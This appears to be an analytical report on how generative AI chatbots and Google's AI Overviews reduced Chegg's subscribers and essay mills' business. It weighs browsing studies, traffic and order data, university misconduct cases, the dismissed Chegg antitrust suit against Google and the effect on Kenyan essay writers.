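The half-life shortened from more than four years to about nine months, then lengthened slightly in the summer of 2026. The lengthening may not mean much, because academic revenue had dropped by about $28 million between the second and third quarters of 2025, more than the usual summer dip. The change from a year earlier includes that drop for the second quarter of 2026 but not for the third.

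Chegg's forecast also gives little reason to expect the decline to slow for long. The company projected total revenue of $38 million to $40 million for the last quarter of 2026, down from about $72.7 million a year earlier. If Skilling holds at $16.4 million, the midpoint of that range leaves about $22.6 million for Academic Services, compared with about $55 million in the last quarter of 2025. The half-life of Academic Services revenue would again be a little over nine months. Chegg may do better, as it did in the third quarter, when it forecast $43 million to $44 million. If it beats the midpoint by the same margin, the half-life would be closer to eleven months.

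Chegg's skilling segment has been steadier than the rest of the company, but it has also weakened. In November 2025 Chegg said it expected the segment to keep growing at a double-digit pace. The segment's revenue instead rose by 9% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2% in the second, then fell in the third. Part of the segment sells to individual learners, who can turn to AI as students do.

Chegg may stop reporting separate results for its two businesses. In August 2026 it stopped forecasting Skilling revenue separately, saying the businesses were becoming more integrated, though it still reported separate results for the following quarter. If it stops reporting those too, outsiders will have only total revenue, which is becoming less informative about homework help.

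### Rival platforms

Chegg names Course Hero, Quizlet, Brainly and Khan Academy as the main competitors to its homework subscription. The first three are private companies that do not report quarterly revenue or paying subscribers. Khan Academy is a charity that gives its lessons away, so it has no comparable subscription business. The user totals that platforms advertise can include millions of people who have never paid, so they do not show how many subscribers a platform has.

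The prices investors or buyers have paid for such companies offer a little more information. Investors valued Course Hero at $3.6 billion in December 2021, but that was during the same boom that had lifted Chegg's shares. It was also before ChatGPT's release, so the valuation doesn't show what happened afterwards.

In May 2023, the month of Chegg's warning, the American college bookseller Barnes & Noble Education sold its student-help business, including the homework site Bartleby, for about $20 million. The buyer was Learneo, Course Hero's parent company. Barnes & Noble Education had paid $58.5 million in 2017 for Student Brands, which was only one part of that business. The low price is consistent with buyers expecting homework subscriptions to lose value. But the seller was short of cash and used the proceeds to pay down debt, so its bargaining position would have been weaker even without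 ChatGPT.

No public series of paying subscribers exists for Chegg's rivals, so it is unclear whether the homework-help market as a whole shrank as fast as Chegg did. A student who left Chegg for Course Hero would count as a lost subscriber in Chegg's results, although the market would have kept a customer. If many students did this, the market shrank more slowly than Chegg. If its rivals lost customers just as quickly, Chegg's twelve-month half-life may be close to that of the whole market.

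## How much of Chegg's decline AI caused

Chegg had 5.3 million subscribers in spring 2022 and 2.6 million in spring 2025. The claim that AI caused this loss needs four premises:

- Students took up generative AI.
- Students who took it up stopped using homework sites.
- Without AI, they would have kept subscribing and new students would have kept joining.
- No other cause explains when the losses came.

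New students matter because a shortage of sign-ups can shrink the subscriber count even if nobody cancels because of AI.

AI could have drawn these students away from Chegg in two ways. They could ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022, or they could search Google and read an AI Overview, the AI-written answer above the search results, without ever visiting Chegg. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 and extended them to more than 100 countries that October. Chegg had already lost 900,000 subscribers by spring 2024, so AI Overviews can account for at most the other 1.8 million, or two-thirds of the loss.

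### When students took up AI

*The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 30% of American college students had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in the 2022–23 academic year. Of those, 46% used it somewhat or very frequently, which makes frequent users about 14% of all students. Chegg's subscriber count fell by 9% from spring 2022 to spring 2023. If frequent users were as common among Chegg's customers as among all students, about two-thirds of them would have had to leave, or never join, to account for the whole drop. This is possible, but it would be a large effect for a product that was about six months old.

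The next two years fit the AI explanation better. The share of British undergraduates using AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025, and Chegg lost about 40% of its subscribers between spring 2024 and spring 2025, its steepest recorded loss. Most of Chegg's revenue came from the United States, so the British figures are only a rough guide to its customers.

After that, Chegg's decline no longer matches the growth in AI use. AI use among British undergraduates rose only to 95% in 2026, yet Chegg's academic revenue fell faster in the first half of 2026 than it had in 2025. First-time users can't explain this, because few students had yet to try AI. Existing users may have trusted AI with more of their work, or the shortage of sign-ups in 2025 may still have been reducing Chegg's revenue.

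### What people did after adopting a chatbot

Padilla and colleagues used Comscore's records of desktop browsing by a panel of American households. Unlike surveys of AI use, these records show which websites students abandoned. Among 74,940 regularly active users in 2022 and 2023, the researchers identified 2,041 who had adopted a chatbot, meaning that they used one at least once a week for three weeks in a row.

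These people adopted at different times between December 2022 and December 2023. Padilla and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, with later adopters as controls for earlier ones. They left out people who never adopted, who may differ from adopters in ways that also affect their browsing. They also adjusted for visits to email, shopping and news sites, so that they would not mistake a week of heavier computer use for an effect of AI.

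Padilla and colleagues found no significant change in adopters' use of search engines in weeks 3 to 19 after adoption. In weeks 20 to 47, adopters made 7.1 fewer searches a week than they otherwise would have, equal to 21.7% of their earlier average of 32.7. Padilla and colleagues think people needed time to learn what a chatbot could do.

Both estimates are imprecise. The later one has a standard error of 3.5 searches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no fall to a 43% fall. The estimate for weeks 3 to 19 is compatible with a fall of up to 12%, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks. Padilla and colleagues also repeated the analysis 100 times with random adoption dates. Those estimates clustered around zero, so a general drift in browsing is unlikely to have produced the original result.

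Searches that contained a question word, such as "how" or "why", fell by 33%, and this estimate is more precise. These searches are also closer to what a student types when stuck on a problem. Padilla and colleagues estimate that searches consisting only of a website's name, which is how an existing subscriber might look for Chegg, fell by 30%, but the error is too large to distinguish this from zero. Although they report no decline in these searches, the data don't show that people who already knew which site they wanted kept going there.

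The 20-week delay casts doubt on the usual account of Chegg's decline. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so even its first users did not reach 20 weeks of use until mid-April 2023. But Chegg's subscriber count was already down 5% in the first quarter of that year, and its chief executive dated the surge of student interest in ChatGPT to March. Students may have learned to use it faster than other people because they had deadlines to meet and classmates to learn from. If they did not, something other than AI caused much of that first drop.

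### The estimate for education websites

Padilla and colleagues ran the same comparison on education websites, using the 1,886 adopters who had visited such sites at least occasionally. They counted page calls, the requests a browser sends to a website, several of which can come from loading one page. The table gives their estimates for weeks 20 to 47, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

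| Weekly measure | Average before adoption | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page calls, all education sites | 169.7 | −151.5 | −280 to −23 |
| Page calls, learning management systems | 62.2 | −23.1 | −51 to +4 |
| Page calls, online learning platforms | 55.8 | −123.8 | −230 to −17 |
| Number of different education sites | 1.29 | −0.52 | −0.85 to −0.19 |

Taken at face value, the first row means adopters cut their use of education sites by 89%. The interval runs from 13% to 165%, but visits can't fall by more than 100%. For online learning platforms, even the central estimate is more than twice the earlier average.

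A difference-in-differences estimate can exceed the starting level when the control group's use rises. Suppose both groups begin at 60 calls a week, then adopters drop to 30 while people who have not yet adopted rise to 150. The estimated effect is −30 − 90 = −120 calls, twice the adopters' starting level. This estimate makes sense only if the adopters would also have risen to 150 without AI.

The school calendar makes this hard to believe for education sites. For someone who adopted a chatbot in April 2023, week 20 fell around the start of the new school year. By then the remaining controls were people who took up AI in the autumn, some perhaps because they had just started a course, and some of the April adopters had presumably graduated. Neither change would show up in the adjustment for email, shopping and news. Assigning random adoption dates would not reveal the problem either, because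 it breaks any link between adopting AI and starting a course.

The figures for learning management systems, such as Canvas and Blackboard, add to this doubt. Schools and universities use these systems to distribute materials and collect assignments, which a chatbot can't do for them. Yet adopters' page calls to these systems fell by an estimated 37%, although the interval around that estimate just includes zero. Padilla and colleagues suggest that adopters may have taken fewer practice quizzes, posted less on discussion boards or finished assignments faster. Another explanation is that some adopters were no longer taking courses and would have needed less homework help even without AI.

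A small number of heavy users also dominate the averages. In at least half of the weeks before adoption, a person in this group made no calls to education sites, while in the busiest 5% of weeks the count was above 950. The number of different sites a person visited is less sensitive to such extremes. It fell by 40% (interval 15% to 66%) and is probably the study's best single measure of whether adopters gave up education sites.

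The effect also came mainly from the earliest adopters. Padilla and colleagues estimated a loss of 176 calls a week for that group, compared with 29 and 90 for two groups that adopted later in the first half of 2023. Neither of the smaller estimates differs significantly from zero, and the errors are so large that the three groups may not differ from one another.

### Whether the estimate applies to Chegg

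Comscore's education category covers much more than homework help. Padilla and colleagues checked by hand its 107 largest domains, which received 85.5% of the category's page calls, and removed six that were unrelated to education. Their examples of online learning platforms are the language app Duolingo, the textbook publisher Cengage and Edgenuity, which sells courses to schools. Chegg appears in their paper only in a footnote about its lawsuit against Google, so it is unclear how much of the measured traffic, if any, was Chegg's.

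Of the 170 weekly calls, about 126 went to sites that sell to institutions. Many of those visits must have been for coursework that schools had assigned on platforms they chose. A student may spend less time on such a platform when a chatbot supplies the answers, but the platform does not lose a subscription as a result. Sites that sell subscriptions to learners are closer to Chegg. Their estimated loss was 110 calls a week, about twice their earlier average of 54, so it again implies an implausible percentage drop.

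The study supports the premise that people who start using chatbots use education sites less, but the 89% figure can't be applied to Chegg's subscribers. The records also leave out phones, which many students use for homework. They end in 2023, before AI Overviews existed, so the study tests only the effect of chatbots, and only for the period when Chegg was losing subscribers slowly.

### Classrooms, enrolment and prices

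The return to classrooms is the most obvious rival explanation. Online exams had brought Chegg extra customers, and it was likely to lose some of them once universities went back to invigilated exams. But most American campuses had reopened by autumn 2021, and Chegg's annual subscriber count still peaked in 2022. The effect may have been delayed, since students who started using Chegg in 2020 may have kept using it until they graduated. Those students would have left gradually as successive classes finished, so their departure does not easily explain a 40% loss in a single year, four years after the first lockdowns.

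Chegg's growth was already slowing before ChatGPT, which is a better reason to doubt a high estimate of AI's effect than to doubt that AI had any effect. The slowdown is a reason not to assume that the pandemic boom would have continued. Slowing growth can also turn into decline without any outside shock, once a company has reached most of the students willing to pay. But a saturated market usually levels off, while Chegg's shrank by half.

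American undergraduate enrolment grew in both 2023 and 2024, so a shortage of students does not explain Chegg's loss of customers. Enrolment would have had to fall by about 40% in a year to account for the loss up to spring 2025.

Chegg's prices do not explain the timing either. If a price rise had driven customers away, the remaining ones would have been paying more, but revenue per subscriber fell by 2% or 3% in the year to the last quarter of 2024. A subscription did become expensive relative to chatbots, which could now give students worked solutions for free. But that is one of the ways AI would have caused the decline, rather than a separate explanation.

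Without subscriber counts for Chegg's competitors, nobody can rule out that some students switched to another paid homework site. But if Chegg had lost 40% of its subscribers to rivals in one year, at least one of those rivals would have grown noticeably.

### The lawsuit against Google

Chegg sued Google in February 2025, accusing it of breaking antitrust law through AI Overviews. The lawsuit is believed to be the first by a single company to make that accusation, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's AI Previews Erode the Internet, Educational Tech Company Says in Lawsuit* (2025).

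Chegg argued that websites had long let Google copy their pages for its search results in exchange for visitors. Chegg said Google was now using its control of search to make publishers supply material for AI answers too, that those answers kept visitors away, and that publishers who refused risked disappearing from search results. In its complaint, quoted by Fortune (2025), Chegg also warned of an internet in which "users never leave Google's walled garden".

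In its July 2025 motion to dismiss Chegg's lawsuit, Google argued that AI Overviews improved its product by giving users the information they want more efficiently, according to MLex (2025). It also argued that it does not have to deal with Chegg on Chegg's preferred terms, and that Chegg does not claim to compete with it in the market at issue. A Google spokesperson said that AI Overviews help people discover more content and that Google sends billions of clicks to websites every day, according to Digital Watch's *Google faces lawsuit over AI search impact on publishers*.

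The total number of clicks across the web is a poor guide to what happened to Chegg, because a stable total can hide large losses for some sites. Padilla and colleagues found no significant change in total visits from search engines to websites after people adopted chatbots, but visits to the sites that got the fewest referrals fell by about 21%, an estimate at the edge of statistical significance. Their data predate AI Overviews.

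Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case on 30 September 2026, together with a similar one from Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*. He had rejected another publisher's claims in March, after which Chegg and Penske asked for a hearing to explain how their cases differed, according to MLex's *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss* (2026).

The main weakness in the publishers' case was their alleged bargain with Google. Mehta wrote that publishers expected Google to send them traffic, "but an expectation is not an agreement" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The other claims failed for different reasons, according to 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*. The publishers had accused Google of tying, which means forcing customers who want one product to take a second,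 but they had not shown that search and AI Overviews were separate products. They had also defined the market that Google was allegedly trying to monopolise too vaguely. The case ended without a decision on their state-law claims.

Federal rules normally give Chegg 30 days to appeal. The ruling does not decide whether Google's use of publishers' work infringes copyright. Mehta expressed some sympathy for creators whose work Google repurposes without paying, but said that antitrust law could not substitute for legislation.

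MobileSyrup's *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuits over Google AI Overviews* (2026) summarizes the ruling as holding that AI search features may hurt traffic without being illegal. The judge did not find that they had hurt Chegg. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether the alleged facts would break the law if they were true, so neither side had to prove what had happened to Chegg's visitors.

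### What the traffic figures show

Chegg's main evidence was a fall in visits from non-subscribers. These visits were down 49% in January 2025, compared with 8% in the second quarter of 2024, according to the company statement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sued Over AI Overviews For Hurting Traffic & Revenue*.

AI Overviews should hurt Chegg most by keeping non-subscribers from reaching its site. A student who already pays for Chegg can go straight there, while one who has never used it often finds it by typing a homework question into Google. If that student doesn't visit, Chegg loses a possible sign-up. In the earlier example of a service that loses 10% of its subscribers each month, halving sign-ups cut the number of subscribers by 36% in a year. That is close to the roughly 40% of subscribers Chegg lost between spring 2024 and spring 2025, although Chegg's monthly cancellation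 rate may have been quite different from 10%.

The timing fits AI Overviews, which Google launched in the middle of that second quarter, but it fits chatbots nearly as well because student use of AI also rose sharply in 2024. Chegg had reason to emphasise Google in a lawsuit, since it might win damages from Google but not from students who preferred ChatGPT. But in May 2023, before AI Overviews existed, Chegg had told investors that ChatGPT was the problem.

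A simple identity separates the possible causes:

visits from Google = homework searches × share of searches in which Google shows Chegg × share of those showings that end in a click

Students who go straight to a chatbot search Google less. A change in Google's rankings alters how often Chegg appears in the results. AI Overviews mainly reduce the share of students who click, because the answer is already on the results page. Any or all of these could have caused the 49% fall.

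If students were making 21.7% fewer homework searches by January 2025, as Padilla and colleagues estimated for adopters' searches in general, the other two factors together would have had to fall by 35% to bring visits down by 49%. If students were making 33% fewer, the estimate for question searches, the other two factors would have had to fall by only 24%. Both estimates come from 2023 and cover people of all ages, so this calculation cannot determine how much of the decline chatbots caused. It does suggest that chatbots alone are unlikely to explain the lost visits, unless students cut their searches much more than other adopters did.

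The investor Tunguz published estimates relevant to the ranking factor from Semrush, a company that monitors search results. By these estimates, Chegg's visitors from unpaid search results fell by 34% within months, from 5.6 million to 3.7 million, and the number of search phrases for which Chegg appeared fell by 68%, from 11.1 million to 3.5 million. Tunguz concluded that Google's AI was intercepting the traffic.

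The second figure, the fall in the number of phrases, probably has another cause, at least in part. An AI Overview can appear above a link to Chegg without removing it, and students who stop searching don't change which pages Google lists. More likely, Google ranked Chegg's pages lower or Semrush changed what it monitors. The lost phrases must also have brought relatively few visitors each, since visitors per phrase roughly doubled. If Google did demote Chegg for reasons unrelated to AI, an ordinary change in search rankings caused some of the decline blamed on AI Overviews.

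The two AI routes have since become harder to tell apart. In October 2024, OpenAI began adding web search to ChatGPT, first for paying subscribers, then for free users with accounts and finally for everyone. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracks this rollout through household browsing records. A chatbot can now send students to homework sites as well as replace those sites. Any visitors this brought Chegg did not reverse its losses. EconoTimes reported that weaker site traffic was still reducing Chegg's subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026.

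### A range for AI's share

The share of the loss that AI caused depends on how many subscribers Chegg would have had without it. The table applies four assumptions about the following three years to the 5.3 million subscribers Chegg had in spring 2022, and compares each result with the 2.6 million it actually had in spring 2025.

| Assumed change per year without AI | Expected subscribers, spring 2025 | Shortfall | Shortfall as a share of the actual loss |
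|---|---|---|---|
| 5% growth | 6.1 million | 3.5 million | 131% |
| No change | 5.3 million | 2.7 million | 100% |
| 5% decline | 4.5 million | 1.9 million | 72% |
| 10% decline | 3.9 million | 1.3 million | 47% |

AI's share of the decline exceeds 100% in the first row because that row assumes subscriber numbers would have grown without AI, so AI's effect includes the missed growth as well as the actual loss. For AI to have caused none of the decline, the subscriber count would have had to shrink by 21% a year without it.

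A decline of 10% a year is a pessimistic assumption for a service that was still growing just before ChatGPT appeared. Given the end of the pandemic boom, an assumption between no change and a 5% annual decline is easier to defend. The shortfall is then roughly three-quarters of the loss or more. Changes in Google's rankings may have caused some of that shortfall, so it is an upper estimate of AI's share under any given assumption.

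The evidence that AI caused Chegg's decline is much weaker for the first two years than for the third. A 10% annual decline would have left Chegg with 4.3 million subscribers in spring 2024, slightly fewer than the 4.4 million it had, so an analyst who assumes that rate can explain the losses up to then without AI. At the same rate, Chegg would have lost about 440,000 subscribers over the following year, but it lost 1.8 million. The share-price crash of May 2023, the best-known evidence that ChatGPT was destroying Chegg, therefore comes from the period when AI's effect on subscribers is hardest to establish.

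Chegg could probably narrow the range with its own search records. Google tells website owners how often their pages appear in search results and how often people click on them, so Chegg could distinguish lost rankings from lost clicks. Those records might have become evidence at trial, but the case ended before then.

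## What visits, orders and misconduct cases show about essay mills

Chegg has to publish its financial results because its shares are publicly traded. Most essay mills are private, and many have good reason to avoid attention. Times Higher Education reports that price-comparison websites list up to 1,000 of them, most of them overseas and hard to track down. A firm can run several sites under different names, or close one and open another. Where the trade is illegal, honest accounts would be evidence against the firm. Some mills advertise how many orders they have completed, but a mill that uses fake photographs on its writers' profiles may also publish inaccurate sales figures.

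Outsiders cannot directly count the pages that people are paid to write for essay mills, so they rely on the available proxies, which are visits to the mills' websites, orders that pass through marketing firms, and misconduct cases that universities prove against students.

### Visits

Comas Forgas, Vallespir Adillón and colleagues, in *Contract Cheating Websites In Spain (2019–2024)*, tracked visits to 44 Spanish sites. Visits from unpaid search results surged during the pandemic, probably because more assessment was remote. They declined from 2023 as generative AI tools spread.

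The decline began before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, so they cannot have started it. The end of the pandemic boom is harder to rule out as a cause. Comas Forgas and colleagues suggest only that AI may have reduced students' reliance on paid services.

*Contract Cheating Websites in Spain* (2025), a conference paper on 63 sites over the same six years, seems to show the opposite. It reports a significant increase in visits from unpaid search, particularly between 2021 and 2023, and links this to the pandemic rather than to AI.

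Both findings can be true. Suppose a group of sites had 100,000 visits in 2021, 150,000 in 2022, 130,000 in 2023 and 90,000 in 2024. Visits would be 30% higher in 2023 than in 2021, even though they began to decline in 2023. The findings would conflict only if visits to the 63 sites kept rising through 2023 while visits to the 44 sites were falling.

Even that is possible, because the two samples contain different numbers of sites and no official list exists to draw them from. Comas-Forgas, Pavlakis and Álvarez-García, in *Commercialising academic dishonesty*, examined 40 Spanish sites and found that they present themselves as legitimate. Researchers may reasonably disagree about which of these count as essay mills.

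The date of the list also affects how large the decline looks. A researcher who looks up past traffic for the mills operating in 2024 will miss any that closed in 2023, so the decline will look too small. A list from 2019 will make the decline look too large because it misses customers who moved to newer sites. Suspect sites appear faster than the authorities can identify them, according to Times Higher Education's *Essay mill websites ‘get more hits than there are people on campus’*.

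Unpaid search also accounted for only 53.31% of visits in the 63-site sample. If those visits fell by 30% and all others held steady, total visits would fall by 16%. *Advertising in search engines of the Spanish contract cheating websites*, an earlier study of 36 Spanish firms, found that adverts brought in more visitors than unpaid search did. In the 44-site study, adverts brought in fewer visitors than unpaid search, but those visitors engaged more with the sites. If they were also more likely to buy, orders may have held up better than search visits.

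Many visitors to essay mills' websites never intended to buy anything. The mills publish free articles on essay topics and outlines, partly to attract students searching for ideas. A chatbot can supply topics just as easily, and the mill then loses a visit without losing a sale. Visits can therefore fall faster than orders if chatbots mainly replace the free articles, or more slowly if they mainly replace the essays.

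The main traffic data on English-language mills come from Joseph Thibault, who runs Cursive, a company that sells software for verifying who wrote an assignment. He built a database of essay mills so that universities could block them on campus networks. Carrigan's *Have LLMs destroyed essay mills?* draws on Thibault's data, which show that traffic to the mills has declined significantly but the mills have not died off. Traffic to services that offer students AI writing help, including tools that make AI text seem human, has jumped.

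Thibault's company sells a product that is worth more if students are still cheating, so he has a commercial reason to stress that the mills have survived, but not that they have shrunk. Carrigan considers the data good initial evidence, provided the database is reasonably representative.

Some of the rise in traffic to AI writing services may be new demand, so the rise does not measure substitution. The two groups of sites also leave out students who stop buying essays and use ChatGPT itself.

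### One marketer's orders

Some marketing companies earn commission by sending students to essay mills, so their records connect visits with purchases. PropellerAds' *AI Killed These Verticals… Or Maybe Not?* gives figures from Dmitry Leiko, head of the search-marketing agency Lejme. The agency ran a website that attracted people searching for essay-related phrases and sent them to partner platforms where they could order a paper. The figures are the operator's own and cover only that site.

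| | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 418,441 | 402,723 | −4% |
| Orders | 2,035 | 287 | −86% |
| Orders per 1,000 clicks | 4.86 | 0.71 | −85% |

In 2022, 2,035 of the site's 418,441 clicks led to an order, a conversion rate of 0.49%. In 2023, 287 of 402,723 did, or 0.07%.

At the 2022 conversion rate, the 2023 traffic would have produced about 1,959 orders, so the slight fall in clicks explains only about 76 of the 1,748 lost orders. Traffic figures alone would have shown almost none of the decline in this business.

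Visits can be this misleading because buyers made up so little of the traffic. If each lost order had involved nine clicks, losing those buyers would explain the entire fall in clicks. The other visitors may have been looking for free material all along. Or the same kinds of student may have kept coming, looked at the prices and gone to a chatbot instead. The totals are consistent with both explanations, and the platforms lose the sale in either case.

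The first column covers a year that was almost over when ChatGPT appeared. The timing is suggestive, but Lejme's figures have no comparison group. The orders in its records could have fallen without any change in students' use of AI if a partner platform had raised its prices or changed the rules for crediting Lejme with a sale.

An "order" may not mean a single paper. Lejme earned more than $320,000 in commission in 2022, or about $157 for each of the 2,035 orders. American students paid $20 to $50 a page, so $157 would buy three to eight pages, and a commission is normally only part of the price. Either these customers ordered long papers, or Lejme also earned commission on their later purchases, in which case 2,035 would be closer to a count of new customers.

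Leiko estimated a smaller decline for the wider market. He thought the share of people who clicked on essay-service pages and the share of those who then bought each fell by 15% to 25% after ChatGPT's release. Together, these drops would cut orders by 28% to 44%. That agrees with reports from many platforms, also cited in the PropellerAds article, of 30% to 40% fewer orders in 2023 than in 2022. Lejme's site lost more than twice that share.

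Repeat customers may explain the gap. Lejme found students through search, whereas a mill also sells to past customers, who can return to it directly. If 41% of a mill's orders came from new customers, an 86% fall in those orders would reduce the total by 35%, even if every returning customer kept buying. But returning customers eventually graduate, so such a mill should have kept shrinking. Leiko said the trade had instead stabilised at 60% to 70% of its former turnover, partly by selling AI-related services. If he is right, the mills must have found new customers elsewhere, or the collapse at Lejme was partly specific to its site.

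The market-wide percentages are weaker evidence than Lejme's counts because neither Leiko nor PropellerAds names the platforms behind them. PropellerAds also sells advertising to marketers, so it has a reason to argue, as it does, that AI has not ended their business. But Gizmodo's *Spare a Thought for the Kenyan Essay Writers* describes Kenyan writers who lost work, and their accounts also point to a large fall in orders.

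### Cases at the University of New South Wales

Unlike data on visits and orders, cases that universities prove can include sales that never pass through a public website, such as a deal with a private tutor or someone in a group chat. Phillip Dawson, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Melbourne, told The Sydney Morning Herald in *Did AI Kill the Contract Cheater?* (2026) that there was still room for "bespoke" contract cheating, which costs more and may involve a personal relationship with the provider.

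The University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney recorded 232 proven cases of contract cheating in 2023, down from 261 in 2022, according to its *Student Conduct and Complaints Annual Report 2023* (2024). The Sydney Morning Herald, reporting on the university's next annual report, put the 2024 figure at 132. *UNSW's rising academic misconduct*, in the student publication Noise at UNSW, described the table in that report as showing a 43% reduction, which matches the fall from 232 to 132.

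Because student numbers were growing, proven contract cheating cases fell faster per student than in total. UNSW (2025) recorded 2,274 misconduct cases of all kinds in 2024 and equated them to about 2.8% of its students, which implies roughly 81,000 students. On that basis, proven contract cheating fell from about 4.3 cases per 1,000 students in 2022 to 3.3 in 2023 and 1.6 in 2024.

At first, UNSW did not think AI was ending contract cheating. In its report on 2023, the university wrote that the predicted end "has not come to fruition" and that services were using generative AI themselves. It also saw them marketing more aggressively. One service obtained students' email addresses through a customer's login and impersonated a course coordinator. Aggressive marketing could be a sign of falling sales, but the stolen addresses also made such marketing easier.

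A purchase enters these figures only if somebody suspects it, the school refers it to the central conduct office, and investigators prove it. The count can therefore fall because students buy less work or because staff catch less of it. The second explanation is plausible for 2024, when staff also had AI use to look for.

UNSW's figures show little sign that a surge in AI investigations kept the central office from pursuing contract cheating. Recorded cases of AI misuse rose 219%, from 166 in 2023 to 530 in 2024, but much of that rise came from a change in record-keeping. The 166 were all serious cases that schools had referred to the central office, and UNSW did not record AI cases that schools handled themselves that year. In 2024 it did, and they made up two-thirds of the proven AI cases. That leaves about 180 serious cases, only slightly more than the year before.

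Attention may instead have shifted in the schools, which handled about 350 AI cases in 2024 as low-level plagiarism. A marker who reads a suspiciously bland essay may now think of ChatGPT first, and if the school treats the case as minor AI misuse, nobody checks whether the student paid for the work. UNSW had already found students who paid a service for work without knowing that the service had produced it largely with AI. Such mistakes could explain the whole drop of 100 contract cheating cases only if more than a quarter of the 350 AI cases involved undetected purchases. That seems high, though some misclassification is likely.

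UNSW shows no sign of having become less vigilant overall, though it could still have become worse at catching bought essays. Total recorded misconduct rose by 43% in 2024, which the university attributed largely to better detection and recording of minor plagiarism and poor scholarship. Noise at UNSW also reported an 82% rise in exam misconduct.

Investigators may not prove a case in the same year that the student bought the work. In 2023, UNSW investigated 199 referrals that each concerned a single subject or assessment, and in 78 of them it also found contract cheating in other subjects or assessments. One student had cheated in 16 courses. In another case, a service sent out an advert with a screenshot of a former customer's high mark. The university identified the customer, who had already graduated, found contract cheating in all six of the customer's courses, and revoked the degree.

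Because of this delay, the 2024 figure probably includes some essays that students bought before ChatGPT existed, and new purchases may have fallen sooner than cases did. The number of cases is also a poor measure of how much work writers lost, because a student who bought work in 16 courses may count as one case, the same as a student who bought a single essay. UNSW also said that contract cheating investigations were taking longer, and a backlog would lower the annual count even if referrals held steady.

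Two other changes, both unrelated to AI, could have reduced contract cheating at UNSW. The university introduced multi-factor authentication, which makes it harder for students to have somebody else log in and sit an online test for them. A federal crackdown on student visas may also have kept out some likely customers. When UNSW investigated 36 international students over fraudulent admissions, it found that most had engaged in contract cheating. Suspected admissions fraud then fell by 74% in 2023, which the university thought the crackdown might explain.

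### Why other universities' figures differ

Deakin University's *Student Academic Integrity* shows the opposite trend. Contract cheating breaches there rose by 22%, from 969 in 2023 to 1,179 in 2024, nearly nine times UNSW's figure. Deakin attributed the rise to technology that proactively searches for contract cheating on a large scale. The count had already more than doubled between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Deakin probably recorded more breaches than UNSW because it searched harder, not because its students bought nine times as many essays. The two universities also counted different things.

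Of Deakin's 1,179 breaches, 427 involved misuse of generative AI, which UNSW records as a separate category, leaving 752 that did not. Whether contract cheating without AI rose or fell at Deakin depends on how many of the 969 breaches in 2023 involved AI. It fell by 22% if none did, and rose by 22% if AI's share was the same in both years.

The University of Sydney's *Academic integrity* page reports a fall in total breaches in 2024, but the university's integrity office suspected that staff were missing some cases and not reporting others. UNSW's figures are easier to interpret because it recorded contract cheating separately from AI misuse, and because other recorded misconduct rose while contract cheating fell. The figures support a real decline in purchases, probably of less than 43% after allowing for misclassified cases, but they come from only one university.

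### The English ban

England outlawed essay mills five months before ChatGPT's release, so any fall in sales between early 2022 and 2023 could be an effect of the law. The *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* made it an offence to provide or arrange cheating services commercially for students at English institutions, or to advertise them to students. Parliament passed it in April 2022, and the offences, which are punishable by a fine, took effect on 28 June. Using such a service is not itself an offence.

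The skills minister, Alex Burghart, also asked internet platforms to help stop essay mills from advertising online, in a letter reproduced in Education Hub's *Essay mills are now illegal* (2022). If the platforms complied, visits to the mills could have fallen even if AI had no effect.

Enforcement has been weak. *Essay mills 'under threat from rise of ChatGPT'* (Times Higher Education, 2023) reported that there had been no prosecutions by March 2023. Carrigan later quoted a BBC report that neither prosecutors nor the education department had any record of an offence reaching a first court hearing. Few people had expected many cases. In England the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to prosecute, and it has less reason to prioritise essay mills than the education regulator that brings cases in Australia. A British Educational Research Association blog post argued that the ban could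 not work properly because buying essays remained legal and many of the largest sites were American.

The ban may have changed behaviour even without a prosecution. Michael Draper, who helped draft it, told Times Higher Education that it had deterred students, although many of the companies still appeared to be operating. Some firms may also have stopped serving English customers to avoid prosecution.

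The ban is nevertheless a poor explanation for most of the evidence from essay mills. It did not apply to students at Spanish universities, yet visits to Spanish sites declined from 2023. It did not apply at UNSW either, and Australia's own law dates from 2020, but UNSW still proved 261 cases in 2022. Lejme may have had English customers, but restrictions on advertising should mainly have reduced its clicks, which barely changed. The law could explain Lejme's figures only if it stopped most visitors from buying, which was still legal, without reducing the number who reached the site.

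This problem affects Thibault's data more, because English students would use English-language mills. Comparing England with Scotland would help to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the ban. Students in both countries gained access to ChatGPT on the same day, but the Act covers only those at English institutions. If visits to essay mills fell equally in both countries, the ban would be an unlikely cause, unless platforms had responded to it by removing adverts across the United Kingdom.

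## What happened to the people who wrote the answers and essays

By September 2026, Nairobi's essay-writing trade had shrunk to almost nothing, according to a New York Times investigation by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur. *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*, The Next Web's summary of their reporting, says at least 40,000 people in the city did homework for overseas students at the trade's peak early in the decade.

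Evidence from universities and marketers points to smaller falls. Proven contract cheating at UNSW fell by 43% in 2024, and the search marketer Dmitry Leiko thought essay mills had stabilised at 60% to 70% of their former turnover. These accounts may be compatible with the one in The Times, because The Times reported later and a mill that produces essays with AI can keep its customers while its writers lose their work. But "almost nothing" is not a measured figure.

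### Two workers in Nairobi

Teresios Bundi, the main interviewee, moved to Nairobi from a farming village in 2011 to study public health. His first essay was two pages long, took him three hours and earned him $7, or $3.50 a page. David, the BBC's student writer, received $2.28 a page. Bundi estimates that he wrote more than 2,500 essays over twelve years, or about four a week.

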